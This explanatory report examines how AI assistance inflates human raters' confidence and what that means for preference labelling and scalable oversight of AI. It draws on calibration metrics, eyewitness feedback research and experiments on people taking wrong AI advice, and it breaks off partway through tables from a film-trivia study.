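# How AI assistance distorts the confidence of human raters, and what that does to AI oversight

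## What a rater's confidence is and how its worth is measured

AI developers pay people, called raters, to judge what their models write, and use the judgments to train and test those models. In the most common task, a rater reads a question and two AI answers and picks the better answer. Some schemes then ask how sure the rater is. For example, if the question is whether two medicines are safe together, the rater might pick answer B and enter "90% sure". A rater's confidence is how likely they say it is that a particular judgment is correct, given as a probability or a rating on a scale.

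A developer who could rely on raters' confidence figures would give confident judgments more weight in training than doubtful ones. But a rater may have an AI assistant that looks up facts or points out flaws, which can make people more confident without making them right more often. Confidence inflation is a rise in confidence that exceeds the rise in accuracy. Measuring it takes some care because confidence can be wrong in two separate ways, only one of which is easy to correct.

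### Preference labels, reward models and scalable oversight

The rater's choice of B over A is a preference label. A preference dataset is a list of such choices, each with its question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a rater may reward an answer for sounding confident even when it is false. So to measure how often raters are right, researchers need gold items, which are tasks whose correct answer they already know. Some interfaces also record how much better B is, for instance on an eight-point scale. The size of the preference is different from confidence, since a rater can be certain that B is very slightly better.

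Nobody can label everything a model writes during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

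A gap of about 2.2 between two scores corresponds to a 90% preference, and adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change that preference. Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels as closely as possible. The scores then guide further training of the main model, so a systematic error in the labels can end up in the main model's behaviour.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human oversight working when tasks get too hard for the raters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Many proposed methods give the human AI help, such as a critic or two models that debate each other. *Debate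 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the aim as getting a reliable reward signal from supervision that is scarce or weaker than the system being supervised.

On some tasks, AI already judges accuracy better than human raters do. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models, each with a gold label of accurate or inaccurate. Raters working alone matched the gold label 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence on them comes from experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reliable oversight despite systematic human error as an open research problem.

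Labels are expensive and noisy, so if confident labels are right more often, giving them more weight gets more out of the same budget. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this with an AI annotator in place of people. They trained a small language model on a share of the human labels, had it label the remaining pairs, and multiplied each pair's influence on training by $2(p-0.5)$, where $p$ is the probability the annotator gave to its own choice. A pair at 90% gets a weight of 0.8, one at 55% gets 0.1, and one at 50% gets zero. With 20% of the human labels, this scheme produced a better model than ordinary training on all of them.

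The gain depends on confidence tracking accuracy. If a human rater's "90% sure" labels are right 55% of the time, the same formula gives them eight times the weight their accuracy justifies.

### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct at that level. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) gives the usual example: if a person reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments, about 70% of them should be correct. Resolution, which psychologists usually call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgments from their mistaken ones, whatever their average confidence.

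A rater can have good calibration without good resolution, or the reverse. Someone who knows they are right 60% of the time and enters "60%" on every item is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. *Metacognition about the past and future* describes this as the best strategy for people who must predict their success before each trial of an unchanging task. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the opposite case, a hypothetical woman who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right and states 90% confidence for every correct answer and 80% for every error. She is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could use her ratings to separate her correct answers from her errors perfectly.

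The expected calibration error is a direct measure of the first quality. Sort the judgments into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ judgments:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The error is 0.38 for Fleming and Lau's overconfident woman and zero for the rater who always enters 60%. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) use the same calculation to compare how accurate people believe an AI is with how accurate it actually is.

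The Brier score takes in both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $f$ and the outcome $c$, which is 1 for a correct judgment and 0 for a mistaken one, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar c(1-\bar c) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j-\bar c_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(\bar c_j-\bar c)^2$$

Here $\bar c$ is overall accuracy, and $\bar c_j$ is accuracy among the $N_j$ judgments at confidence level $f_j$. The first term depends only on how often the person is right. The second is the calibration penalty, and the third, which the formula subtracts, is resolution. The woman's three terms are 0.24, 0.262 and 0.24, for a score of 0.262. The rater who always enters 60% scores 0.24, which is better! On this measure a person whose confidence carries no information about individual answers beats a person whose confidence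 identifies every error. (Fleming and Lau remark that more varied ratings would raise her resolution further. By their own formula it is already at its ceiling, and different numbers would only change the calibration term.)

The usual measure of resolution alone is the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Each point on the curve plots the share of correct judgments with confidence above a cut-off against the share of mistaken judgments above it, and moving the cut-off along the confidence scale traces the curve. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgment carries more confidence than a randomly chosen mistaken one, with ties counting half. An area of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at separating correct judgments from mistaken ones, and an area of 1 means it separates them perfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cautions against confusing this area with the ROC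 area familiar from machine learning, which measures how well a classifier tells the categories themselves apart. The type 2 measure also works with a 1-to-4 confidence scale, where calibration is undefined until someone assigns probabilities to the four points.

People's values are usually well below 1. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people without AI help averaged 0.75 on a short test. That average excludes 64 of the 146 people in the group because they got everything right or everything wrong, which left no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare.

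Measures of resolution are noisy in small samples. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) altered a few ratings in real confidence data, lowering some on correct answers by one point and raising some on errors by one point. All 17 measures in the study fell, as they should. But when Rahnev altered 2% of the ratings, the average fall was only about a third of the measures' normal fluctuation across batches of 50 judgments. The fall matched the normal fluctuation once batches reached 400 judgments. A developer with 50 gold items per rater will struggle to detect a moderate loss of resolution in any one rater.

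The type 2 area tends to rise when people get better at the task itself, as Servajean and Servajean (2026) stress in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. This complicates comparisons of raters with and without AI help. They found a case where the area ranked one language model's confidence above another's, while a measure that corrects for task skill reversed the ranking. The corrected measure is the skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, divided by the person's or model's actual skill. AI help usually aims to change accuracy, and if accuracy rises, the type 2 area should rise too, so an unchanged area after help is weaker reassurance than it looks.

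### Which kinds of inflation recalibration can undo

A rater who produces 100 labels might be 90% sure of 50 of them and get 45 right, and 60% sure of the other 50 and get 30 right. This rater is perfectly calibrated and has respectable resolution. AI help could inflate the rater's confidence without changing any labels, either by raising the 90% ratings to 99% and the 60% ratings to 80%, or by raising only the 60% ratings, to 90%.

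| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Area under type 2 ROC curve | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (before help) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 99% and 80% | 0.145 | 0.70 | 0.189 | 0.165 |
| 90% on everything | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.210 | 0.188 |

The two inflated cases have nearly the same calibration error, but the second does more damage. In the first, a developer with enough gold items can find out that this rater's "99%" means 90% and "80%" means 60%, and correct the numbers. No information is lost, because the ratings are still in the right order. In the second, the rater says "90%" both for labels that are right 90% of the time and for labels that are right 60% of the time. The developer can at best replace that number with the average, 75%, which fixes the calibration but doesn't show which labels were the doubtful ones.

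A developer who checks only whether assisted raters are overconfident on average is checking for the less serious problem. For weighting labels by confidence, it matters whether AI help has made raters as confident in their wrong judgments as in their correct ones.

### When a rater ought to become surer

Not every rise in confidence after AI help is a fault. Suppose the rater who was 90% sure of answer B, and whose 90% can be taken at face value, learns that an assistant with 90% accuracy also picked B. If the two make their errors independently, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. Given that they agree, B is the correct choice with probability

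$$\frac{0.81}{0.81+0.01} \approx 98.8\%$$

The rater should end up surer than either party was alone. *Updating on the Credences of Others*, a philosophy paper by Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), analyses rules for this kind of updating and calls the effect synergy. The simplest such rule multiplies the two parties' odds, here 9 to 1 each, to give 81 to 1. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

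How much confidence a rater should gain from an assistant's agreement depends on whether their errors are independent. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) formally assumes that the human's and the machine's judgments are independent given the correct answer, but adds that this may not hold in many real deployments. For example, a fluent falsehood can fool both. Suppose a rater and an assistant choose between two answers, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement justifies 98.8% confidence. If the assistant errs on half of the items that the rater gets wrong, both are right 85% of the time and both are wrong 5% of the time, so agreement justifies only 94.4%. If they err on exactly the same items, agreement adds no information and the rater should stay at 90%. And if the rater saw the assistant's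 pick before choosing, their agreement may partly reflect deference rather than a separate judgment.

Disagreement matters just as much as agreement. In the independent case, the rater and the assistant disagree 18% of the time, and the rater's confidence should then drop from 90% to 50%. Across all cases of agreement and disagreement, the rater's confidence should still average 90%, because a rater who keeps every original answer has not become more accurate.

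Suppose a rater raises their confidence to 98.8% when the AI agrees with them but leaves it at 90% when the AI disagrees. Their average confidence is now about 97%, while their accuracy is still 90%. Each increase was justified, but confidence across the whole set of labels is about seven points too high. Checking the increases one by one would never reveal this. Raters' overconfidence shows up when we compare, over many gold items, how much their confidence rose after help with how much their accuracy rose.

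Contamination is the inflation of confidence by an outside influence, so the rater in the example is contaminated even though the assistant was good. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) examine when advice makes overconfidence worse. They distinguish revising a best guess from revising the uncertainty around it, which earlier research on advice had tended to treat together. A rater can revise the guess correctly and still misjudge the uncertainty. The eyewitness who grows more certain after hearing "you picked the suspect" is a simpler case, because in the experiments the remark carries no information about whether the witness was right.

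### Three kinds of reversal

Inflated confidence is a weaker guide to a rater's accuracy. A reversal would be worse, because higher confidence would then go with lower accuracy. People can mean three different things by "reversal", and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reversal between conditions occurs when raters randomly assigned AI help are more confident but less accurate than raters without it. This counts against the help, but within each group, the labels given with more confidence may still be more accurate than the rest.

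A reversal within one condition means that among labels made under the same circumstances, the confident ones are right less often than the unsure ones, so the type 2 area falls below 0.5. A stable reversal would still be informative, because a developer who knew about it could give the confident labels less weight than the unsure ones. People find it hard to make that adjustment in their heads. Li and Steyvers had 200 participants judge whether an AI was right, over 50 trials with feedback, and the AI's stated confidence was the only useful cue. When the AI was merely overconfident or underconfident, participants learned to correct for it and were right on 87% or 88% of the last ten trials. When high confidence signalled error, they were right on only 69%, and 44% of them never fully learned to reverse the cue.

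The third kind appears only in pooled data, and it can arise while confidence works correctly in every group. Here is an invented example with 2,000 labels, half from raters working alone and half from raters with AI help:

| | Confident labels | Correct | Unsure labels | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 100 | 90 (90%) | 900 | 630 (70%) |
| With help | 800 | 440 (55%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
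| Pooled | 900 | 530 (58.9%) | 1,100 | 730 (66.4%) |

In both groups, the confident labels are more accurate than the unsure ones. In the pooled data, the unsure labels are more accurate, because most of the confident labels come from the group that is wrong nearly half the time. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The type 2 area is 0.54 without help and 0.52 with it, but 0.46 for the pooled data. A developer who kept only the confident labels to get a cleaner dataset would lower its accuracy from 63% to 58.9%.

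If more confident labels are more often correct both with and without help, pooling the two groups can reverse that pattern only when the group with higher average confidence is less accurate. Such a difference between the groups doesn't always reverse the pooled pattern, because it may be too small. If raters chose when to use the assistant and used it mainly for hard items, some of the gap between 72% accuracy without help and 54% with it would come from the difficulty of the items.

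The pooled case is easy to fix if someone recorded which labels had AI help. The developer can then calibrate each group separately and weight the four cells by 90%, 70%, 55% and 50%, which correctly ranks the unassisted "unsure" labels above the assisted "confident" ones. Without that record, the developer has only two cells, "confident" and "unsure", and recalibrating on stated confidence can't separate the assisted labels from the unassisted ones in each.

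*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* shows that analysing easy and hard trials together also makes people look better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than they are, because difficulty affects both confidence and accuracy. When rating tasks vary in difficulty, raters may score well mostly because they can tell easy questions from hard ones.

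## How feedback changes an eyewitness's confidence

Research on police lineups gives the simplest measurements of contamination. The outside influence can be a single sentence, and the researchers know whether each witness was right because they staged or chose the crime. In a lineup, a witness looks at several people or photographs and tries to pick out the person they saw. One is the suspect, and the others are fillers, whom the police know to be innocent.

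A witness's stated confidence carries great weight in court. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) describes confidence as the main factor in whether people believe an identification. In rulings of 1972 and 1977, the US Supreme Court told judges to consider how confident the witness was, how good a view they had and how closely they paid attention. Witnesses' reports of all three are easy to change after the event. The post-identification feedback effect is the rise in a witness's reported confidence after someone tells them that they picked the suspect.

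### The original experiment

In 1998 the psychologists Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed 352 people security footage of a gunman entering a Target store, then asked them to identify him from five photographs. The gunman wasn't in any of the photographs, but all 352 people picked someone, so they were all wrong. The experimenter told some witnesses, "Good. You identified the actual suspect," told others that the suspect was a different person in the lineup, and gave the rest no feedback. Shortly afterward, all the witnesses answered questions like those lawyers ask at trial, such as how certain they had been when they made the identification.

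*Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) reports that witnesses who had heard the experimenter's praise remembered being more certain, having a better view of the gunman and paying more attention to his face. They were also more willing to testify. Yet all the witnesses had watched the same footage, which ended before the experimenter said anything. Accuracy was zero in every group, so the whole rise in confidence was inflation.

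Witnesses were asked how certain they had been when they chose, so the right answer doesn't depend on anything they heard later. This is true even though a witness who trusts the experimenter has some reason to feel surer after hearing "good".

Telling witnesses that they picked the wrong person affects their remembered confidence less than telling them they were right. In the 1998 experiments, witnesses who were told they were wrong lowered their remembered confidence, but by less than those who were told they were right raised theirs. Wells, Olson and Charman repeated the test with 253 witnesses to a filmed rooftop bombing, again with a lineup that left out the culprit. Remembered confidence averaged about 70% among witnesses who were told they were right, 41% among those who were told nothing, and 44% among those who were told they were wrong, so negative feedback did not lower it. In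 *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, a meta-analysis of the early experiments, Douglass and Steblay (2006) also found smaller effects for negative feedback.

The hypothetical rater updates in the same lopsided way, becoming surer when an AI agrees and staying just as sure when it disagrees. Wells and colleagues suggest that people may revise their memories more readily when the outcome is flattering. They cite a study of the euro's early rises and falls, in which people felt they "knew it all along" mostly when the currency had moved the way they wanted.

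### The size of the effect

A larger meta-analysis, *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014), combined results from 7,000 participants in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015), a doctoral dissertation, highlights the result most relevant to courts. Among mistaken witnesses, 6% of those who had received no feedback reported confidence of 80% or more, compared with 29% of those who had received confirming feedback. A detective who trusted only witnesses at or above 80% would therefore accept nearly five times as many mistaken ones after confirming feedback than after none.

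The average effects show a similar pattern. Slides in the National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* give them in standard deviations, so that questions with different scales can be compared. Feedback raised remembered certainty by 0.98 standard deviations, which puts the average witness with feedback above roughly 84% of those without it. Willingness to testify rose by the same amount. The effect was 0.86 for how easy the identification had felt, 0.58 for the quality of the view and 0.48 for attention. According to Smalarz, feedback reliably had no effect on answers to only two of the standard questions, which were how long the culprit was in view and how far away he was. Both ask for a fact about the scene, while most of the others ask witnesses to rate their own experience.

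Feedback from another witness, not just from an official, can raise confidence. Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe a 1994 experiment by Luus and Wells in which pairs of people saw a staged theft and then separately picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the thief, so every choice was wrong. Witnesses who heard that their partner had picked the same person became more confident. Repeated questioning alone can also raise confidence. Shaw and McClure (1996) staged a classroom interruption and questioned students about it several times. The students were more confident in their answers to repeated questions than to new ones, but no more accurate.

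### Why the link with accuracy suffers

Feedback tends to inflate confidence more in mistaken witnesses than in accurate ones, so recalibration can't undo the inflation as easily as it could an equal rise. Bradfield, Wells and Olson found this asymmetry in a 2002 test of 245 witnesses, and the 2014 meta-analysis found it too.

An experiment by Lebensfeld and Smalarz shows how much feedback can affect a witness's confidence. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport check-in. Half the students then correctly identified him from a lineup, and the other half picked someone else from a lineup that didn't include him. The experimenter told half of each group, "Good job! You got the guy." The witnesses then rated how certain they had been when they chose, from 10% to 100%.

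| Average remembered confidence | Mistaken witnesses | Accurate witnesses | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 51% | 75% | 25 points |
| Confirming feedback | 66% | 84% | 18 points |

Mistaken witnesses gained about 15 points of confidence and accurate ones about 8. With about 32 witnesses in each group, the difference could be due to chance, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that feedback affects mistaken witnesses more.

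Feedback may have raised mistaken witnesses' confidence more partly because they had more room to rise. Accurate witnesses who start at 75% can gain 25 points, while mistaken witnesses who start at 51% can gain 49. In this experiment, both groups gained about a third of the points available to them. Feedback that moves everyone a third of the way to 100% would narrow the gap between the groups.

The experiment's averages and spreads can be used to estimate the area under the type 2 ROC curve, though here it compares many witnesses who each made one choice, not many choices by one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the area falls from about 0.79 without feedback to 0.76 with it, so the link between confidence and accuracy weakened a little but did not reverse. Even after hearing praise, mistaken witnesses were less confident on average (66%) than accurate witnesses who had received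 no feedback (75%).

Feedback of this kind can't produce a reversal between conditions at all, because a remark made after the choice can't make the choice any less accurate. (AI help that reaches a rater before the choice can.)

### Where witnesses get their confidence from

The leading explanation of the effect is the cue-accessibility account. It holds that witnesses don't store a record of how sure they were, how good their view was or how hard they were concentrating, so when someone asks, they work out an answer from whatever information is available. If the experimenter has just said "good", a witness can infer that they must have had a decent view, since they apparently picked the right man. Accurate witnesses can also draw on having recognised the face. Mistaken witnesses have weaker internal cues and rely more on the feedback, which would explain why it inflates their confidence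 more.

After confirming feedback, witnesses seem to report their current confidence as the confidence they had when they chose. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment by Semmler, Brewer and Wells, which Wells and colleagues describe. Among witnesses who received confirming feedback, those who rated how confident they had been when they chose averaged 74.4, and those who rated how confident they were when asked averaged 72.5. If witnesses remembered their earlier confidence, the first average should have been well below the second.

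Witnesses are also bad at noticing that feedback has influenced them. In the rooftop experiment, 65% of those who received confirming feedback denied that it had affected their confidence rating. Among witnesses who denied any influence, those given confirming feedback were still 2.6 points more confident, on a ten-point scale, than those given disconfirming feedback. The difference was 2.9 points among those who admitted being influenced. In the airport experiment, feedback inflated the confidence of witnesses who denied any influence at least as much as that of witnesses who admitted it. Asking people whether feedback swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out whose confidence it changed.

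In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield had witnesses spend three minutes thinking privately about how certain they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid before they received any feedback. Wells and colleagues write that this largely eliminated the feedback's effect, although Smalarz notes that it helped on only some of the questions.

Wells, Olson and Charman also expected time to matter. Two days of thinking about the lineup might give witnesses a settled opinion of their own certainty, which later feedback couldn't easily change. Or the memory might fade, leaving witnesses more dependent on what the experimenter told them. The researchers gave one group feedback and questions immediately, a second group feedback immediately and questions 48 hours later, and a third group both after 48 hours. Remembered confidence after confirming feedback averaged 64%,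 76% and 71%, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers took this as a sign that witnesses store almost no record of their confidence to begin with, so time has nothing to strengthen or weaken. That is a reasonable reading, but this null result is weak support for it, because the researchers calculated that they had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect from delaying the questions. It is clearer that holding back the feedback for two days did not protect witnesses from its influence.

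Confirming feedback can inflate an eyewitness's memory of their confidence even when it comes a week after the identification. *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* (2020) reports two studies in which 907 people watched a mock crime, identified someone under unbiased conditions and immediately stated their confidence. Those who received confirming feedback a week later remembered being more confident than they had originally reported. Comparing each memory with the person's own earlier answer rules out the possibility that this group had been more confident all along. Confidence also rose among people who received no feedback, so some inflation happens without it.

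### What happens to people who rely on the witness

Jurors and judges see a witness's manner as well as a confidence rating. Smalarz and Wells (2014), in *Post-identification feedback to eyewitnesses impairs evaluators' abilities to discriminate*, tested whether feedback to a witness also misleads the people who watch the testimony. They had witnesses make accurate or mistaken identifications, gave some of them confirming feedback and filmed all of them testifying. New participants, the evaluators, then watched the films and judged whether each witness had picked the right person.

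When witnesses had received no feedback, evaluators believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones, so they could tell the two apart, though far from perfectly. When witnesses had received feedback, evaluators believed about 63% of each. If half of all witnesses were accurate, then of those the evaluators believed, 66% would be accurate without feedback and 50% with it, which is no better than chance. Feedback removed the link between believability and accuracy, but this too falls short of a reversal, in which evaluators would have believed mistaken witnesses more often than accurate ones.

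Lebensfeld and Smalarz found a similar but milder pattern when 128 evaluators watched testimony from their airport witnesses. When witnesses had received no feedback, evaluators believed 70.4% of the accurate ones and 32.7% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had received feedback, evaluators believed 68.0% and 57.1%, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Evaluators still rated accurate witnesses who had received feedback significantly higher than mistaken ones on a broader credibility score, so in this experiment feedback weakened the link between accuracy and credibility but did not eliminate it.

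Half of these evaluators also saw a cross-examination, in which the interviewer asked witnesses about the feedback and challenged their answers. By the end, 92% of the witnesses with feedback conceded that it might have affected them. The cross-examination made no significant difference to whom the evaluators believed. They may not have known how much a passing remark can affect a witness, or they may have taken the remark as evidence that the witness was right. *Does post-identification feedback affect evaluations of eyewitness testimony and identification procedures?* (Douglass, Neuschatz and colleagues, 2010) offers some support for the second explanation. Its evaluators watched the identification itself, including the feedback, and rated the praised witnesses more favourably even after being told to disregard the praise.

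In both experiments that compared accurate with mistaken witnesses, feedback raised the believability of mistaken witnesses much more than that of accurate ones, but its effect on the witnesses' own ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. Smalarz and Wells suspected that feedback changes how witnesses come across in ways that a rating scale misses. If so, a study that measures only confidence ratings will underestimate how much feedback misleads the people who hear the testimony.

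### The failed replication

Smalarz's dissertation tested a safeguard to protect evaluators from this effect, but the effect didn't appear in the comparison group. She filmed the testimony of 240 witnesses who had watched the same airport video and showed it to 162 evaluators. Witnesses in the comparison group went straight from the lineup and any feedback to the interview. Evaluators told accurate witnesses in this group from mistaken ones just as well whether or not the witnesses had received feedback. Feedback also didn't make the witnesses more believable overall. Evaluators believed 54.5% of those who had received it and 60.8% of those who hadn't, a difference well within chance.

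Smalarz offers two main explanations. The first is that witnesses in the 2014 experiment answered written questions about their certainty, view and attention immediately after the feedback, before they testified, which may have fixed the inflated answers in their minds. The 2015 witnesses skipped that step. But she notes that Wells, Olson and Charman had found that delaying the questions didn't reduce the effect, which weakens this explanation.

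Her other explanation is that the 2015 interview was longer and asked for more facts, such as how many people were in the check-in line and whether any of them noticed the switch. These questions may have led the witnesses to consult their actual memories. The answers may also have given the evaluators better evidence, because feedback seems to have little effect on what witnesses say about concrete details.

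The airport experiment that Lebensfeld and Smalarz reported fits the first explanation. Its witnesses also answered the written questions between the feedback and the testimony, and the feedback again made evaluators worse at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. This doesn't settle the matter, because the experiments differed in other ways too. All three also share an author and the same type of airport video. The evidence that feedback changes witnesses' own reports comes from thousands of participants in many laboratories, but the evidence that it impairs evaluators comes from only two experiments, and a third did not find the effect.

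Another of Smalarz's results does not fit the cue-accessibility account well. Among witnesses who answered questions about their identification before receiving feedback, feedback raised the share whom evaluators believed from 44.0% to 60.5%, but it helped accurate witnesses as much as mistaken ones. The account predicts that accurate witnesses should depend less on feedback because they have a real memory to draw on. Smalarz suggests that these accurate witnesses may have chosen the right photograph by elimination, without a strong sense of recognition. Evaluators found them unimpressive, which gives this explanation some support. It is plausible, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

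### Real witnesses and wrongful convictions

Mock witnesses know that nobody will go to prison because of their choice, but *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2007) tested the effect of feedback on 134 witnesses to real crimes who attended lineups in the United Kingdom. They answered questions about their memory before and after learning whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. Their first answers reliably separated those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler. Learning the outcome then changed their answers, as it had in the laboratory.

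The field study can't measure accuracy directly. A witness who picks a filler is certainly wrong, but one who picks the suspect may also be wrong, because the suspect may be innocent. For the same reason, ordinary police feedback is dangerous even when it is true. "You picked the suspect" means only that the witness agrees with the police. A witness who picked an innocent suspect hears the same words as one who picked the culprit, so the remark can't help make the correct witness more confident than the mistaken one. Even if no one says it, a witness who is summoned to testify can guess that they picked the suspect.

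The case of McKinley Cromedy, which the legal scholar Brandon Garrett describes in *Judges and Wrongful Convictions*, shows how a witness can become more confident in a mistake. A rape victim in New Jersey looked through thousands of photographs, including Cromedy's, and did not pick him. Almost eight months later she saw him crossing a street and thought he was her attacker. The police brought him in and showed her only him, through one-way glass, and she identified him. At trial she was "absolutely sure". DNA tests later excluded him.

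Garrett studied the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after conviction. Eyewitnesses had misidentified 190 of them (76%). In a later count from the Association for Psychological Science, the share was 68% (239 of 351 exonerations as of 2018). Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of the 190 cases and found that almost all the witnesses were certain by the trial. In 92 of the 161 trials (57%), witnesses said that at an earlier identification they had been uncertain or had identified someone else. In 125 (78%), there was evidence that the police had contaminated the identification, for example with remarks about whom to pick.

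Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) break down the 57% in *Convicting with confidence?* and warn against reading it as the share of witnesses whose confidence rose. In 64 of the trials, the witness had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In 15, the witness said that they had never seen the attacker's face. Witnesses testified in only 34 trials, or 21%, that they had been unsure of their first identification. Even that figure relies on what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier confidence, and feedback distorts such memories. The true share could be higher, and some of the witnesses may have been confident and wrong from the start. Full recordings of the identification existed in just four of the 161 cases.

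The exonerations also include only cases in which the witness was wrong, so they can't show whether confident witnesses are right more often than hesitant ones. They do show that confident witnesses can be wrong and that their mistakes have sent innocent people to prison.

Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that courts should still give some weight to a witness's confidence, but should separate confidence at the first identification from confidence expressed later. Berkowitz and colleagues agree that low confidence at the first identification is a warning sign, but they think some researchers have taken the argument too far, for example by claiming that none of the witnesses in Garrett's 161 cases had been highly confident at first. Hardly anyone recorded what those witnesses said at the time, so nobody knows how confident they were.

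## How AI help changes confidence and its link to accuracy

Unlike a remark made to a witness after a lineup, AI help usually comes while people are still making up their minds, so it can change their answers as well as their confidence. It could inflate their confidence or reverse the link between confidence and accuracy. Most of the experiments find inflated confidence, though one comparison doesn't. The evidence for reversal is much narrower, since it comes from comparisons between groups and only from cases where the AI was wrong.

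### Film questions and an AI that was nearly always wrong

The largest rise in confidence comes from a study of film trivia. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always write "I don't know". The researchers looked for details seldom described online, because a language model would tend to invent an answer about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, participants saw one of three wrong answers saved from the first.

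Only Study 2 measured confidence. The researchers randomly assigned 812 people to four groups, with or without access to the AI and with or without money at stake. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after answering each question, so those who consulted the AI had already seen its advice.

| Study 2 group | Average confidence | Correct | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6 | 28% | 17% |
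| AI, no money | 75.9 | 10% | 1% |
| No AI, money | 37.7 | 33% | 21% |
| AI, money | 73.5 | 17% | 2% |

If we read the scale as a percentage, the people with neither AI nor money were almost perfectly calibrated on average, while those with AI but no money were 66 points too confident.

Part of the rise in confidence came from almost no one in the AI group answering "I don't know". People who gave that answer also rated their confidence, presumably low, which pulled down the average in the group without AI. But even if all those ratings were zero, the other answers in that group would have averaged only about 36, still 40 points below the AI group.

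The share of correct answers dropped from 28% to 10% with the AI's advice, which shows that the AI did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. The group lost nearly two thirds of the answers it would otherwise have got right. By contrast, earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that most people underweight advice from other people, moving only about a third of the way towards it.

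Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so they could expect to earn money by answering only when they were more than 50% likely to be right. Payment reduced how often they consulted the AI, from 5.44 of the six questions to 4.93, and raised accuracy with AI from 10% to 17%. Their confidence hardly changed, and they were still much too willing to answer. At the answer rates in the table, the paid group with AI would have lost about six cents per question, and the paid group without AI would have lost about one cent.

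### The loss of "I don't know"

All five studies measured how often people declined to answer. These are the figures for participants with no money at stake:

| Study | People in the study | What was different | "I don't know" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | Live model | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | Recorded wrong answers | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | Confidence ratings; money for some | 17% | 1% |
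| 3 | 843 | Payment reminders for the paid groups; no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | As in Study 3, but advice appeared unasked | 35% | 1% |

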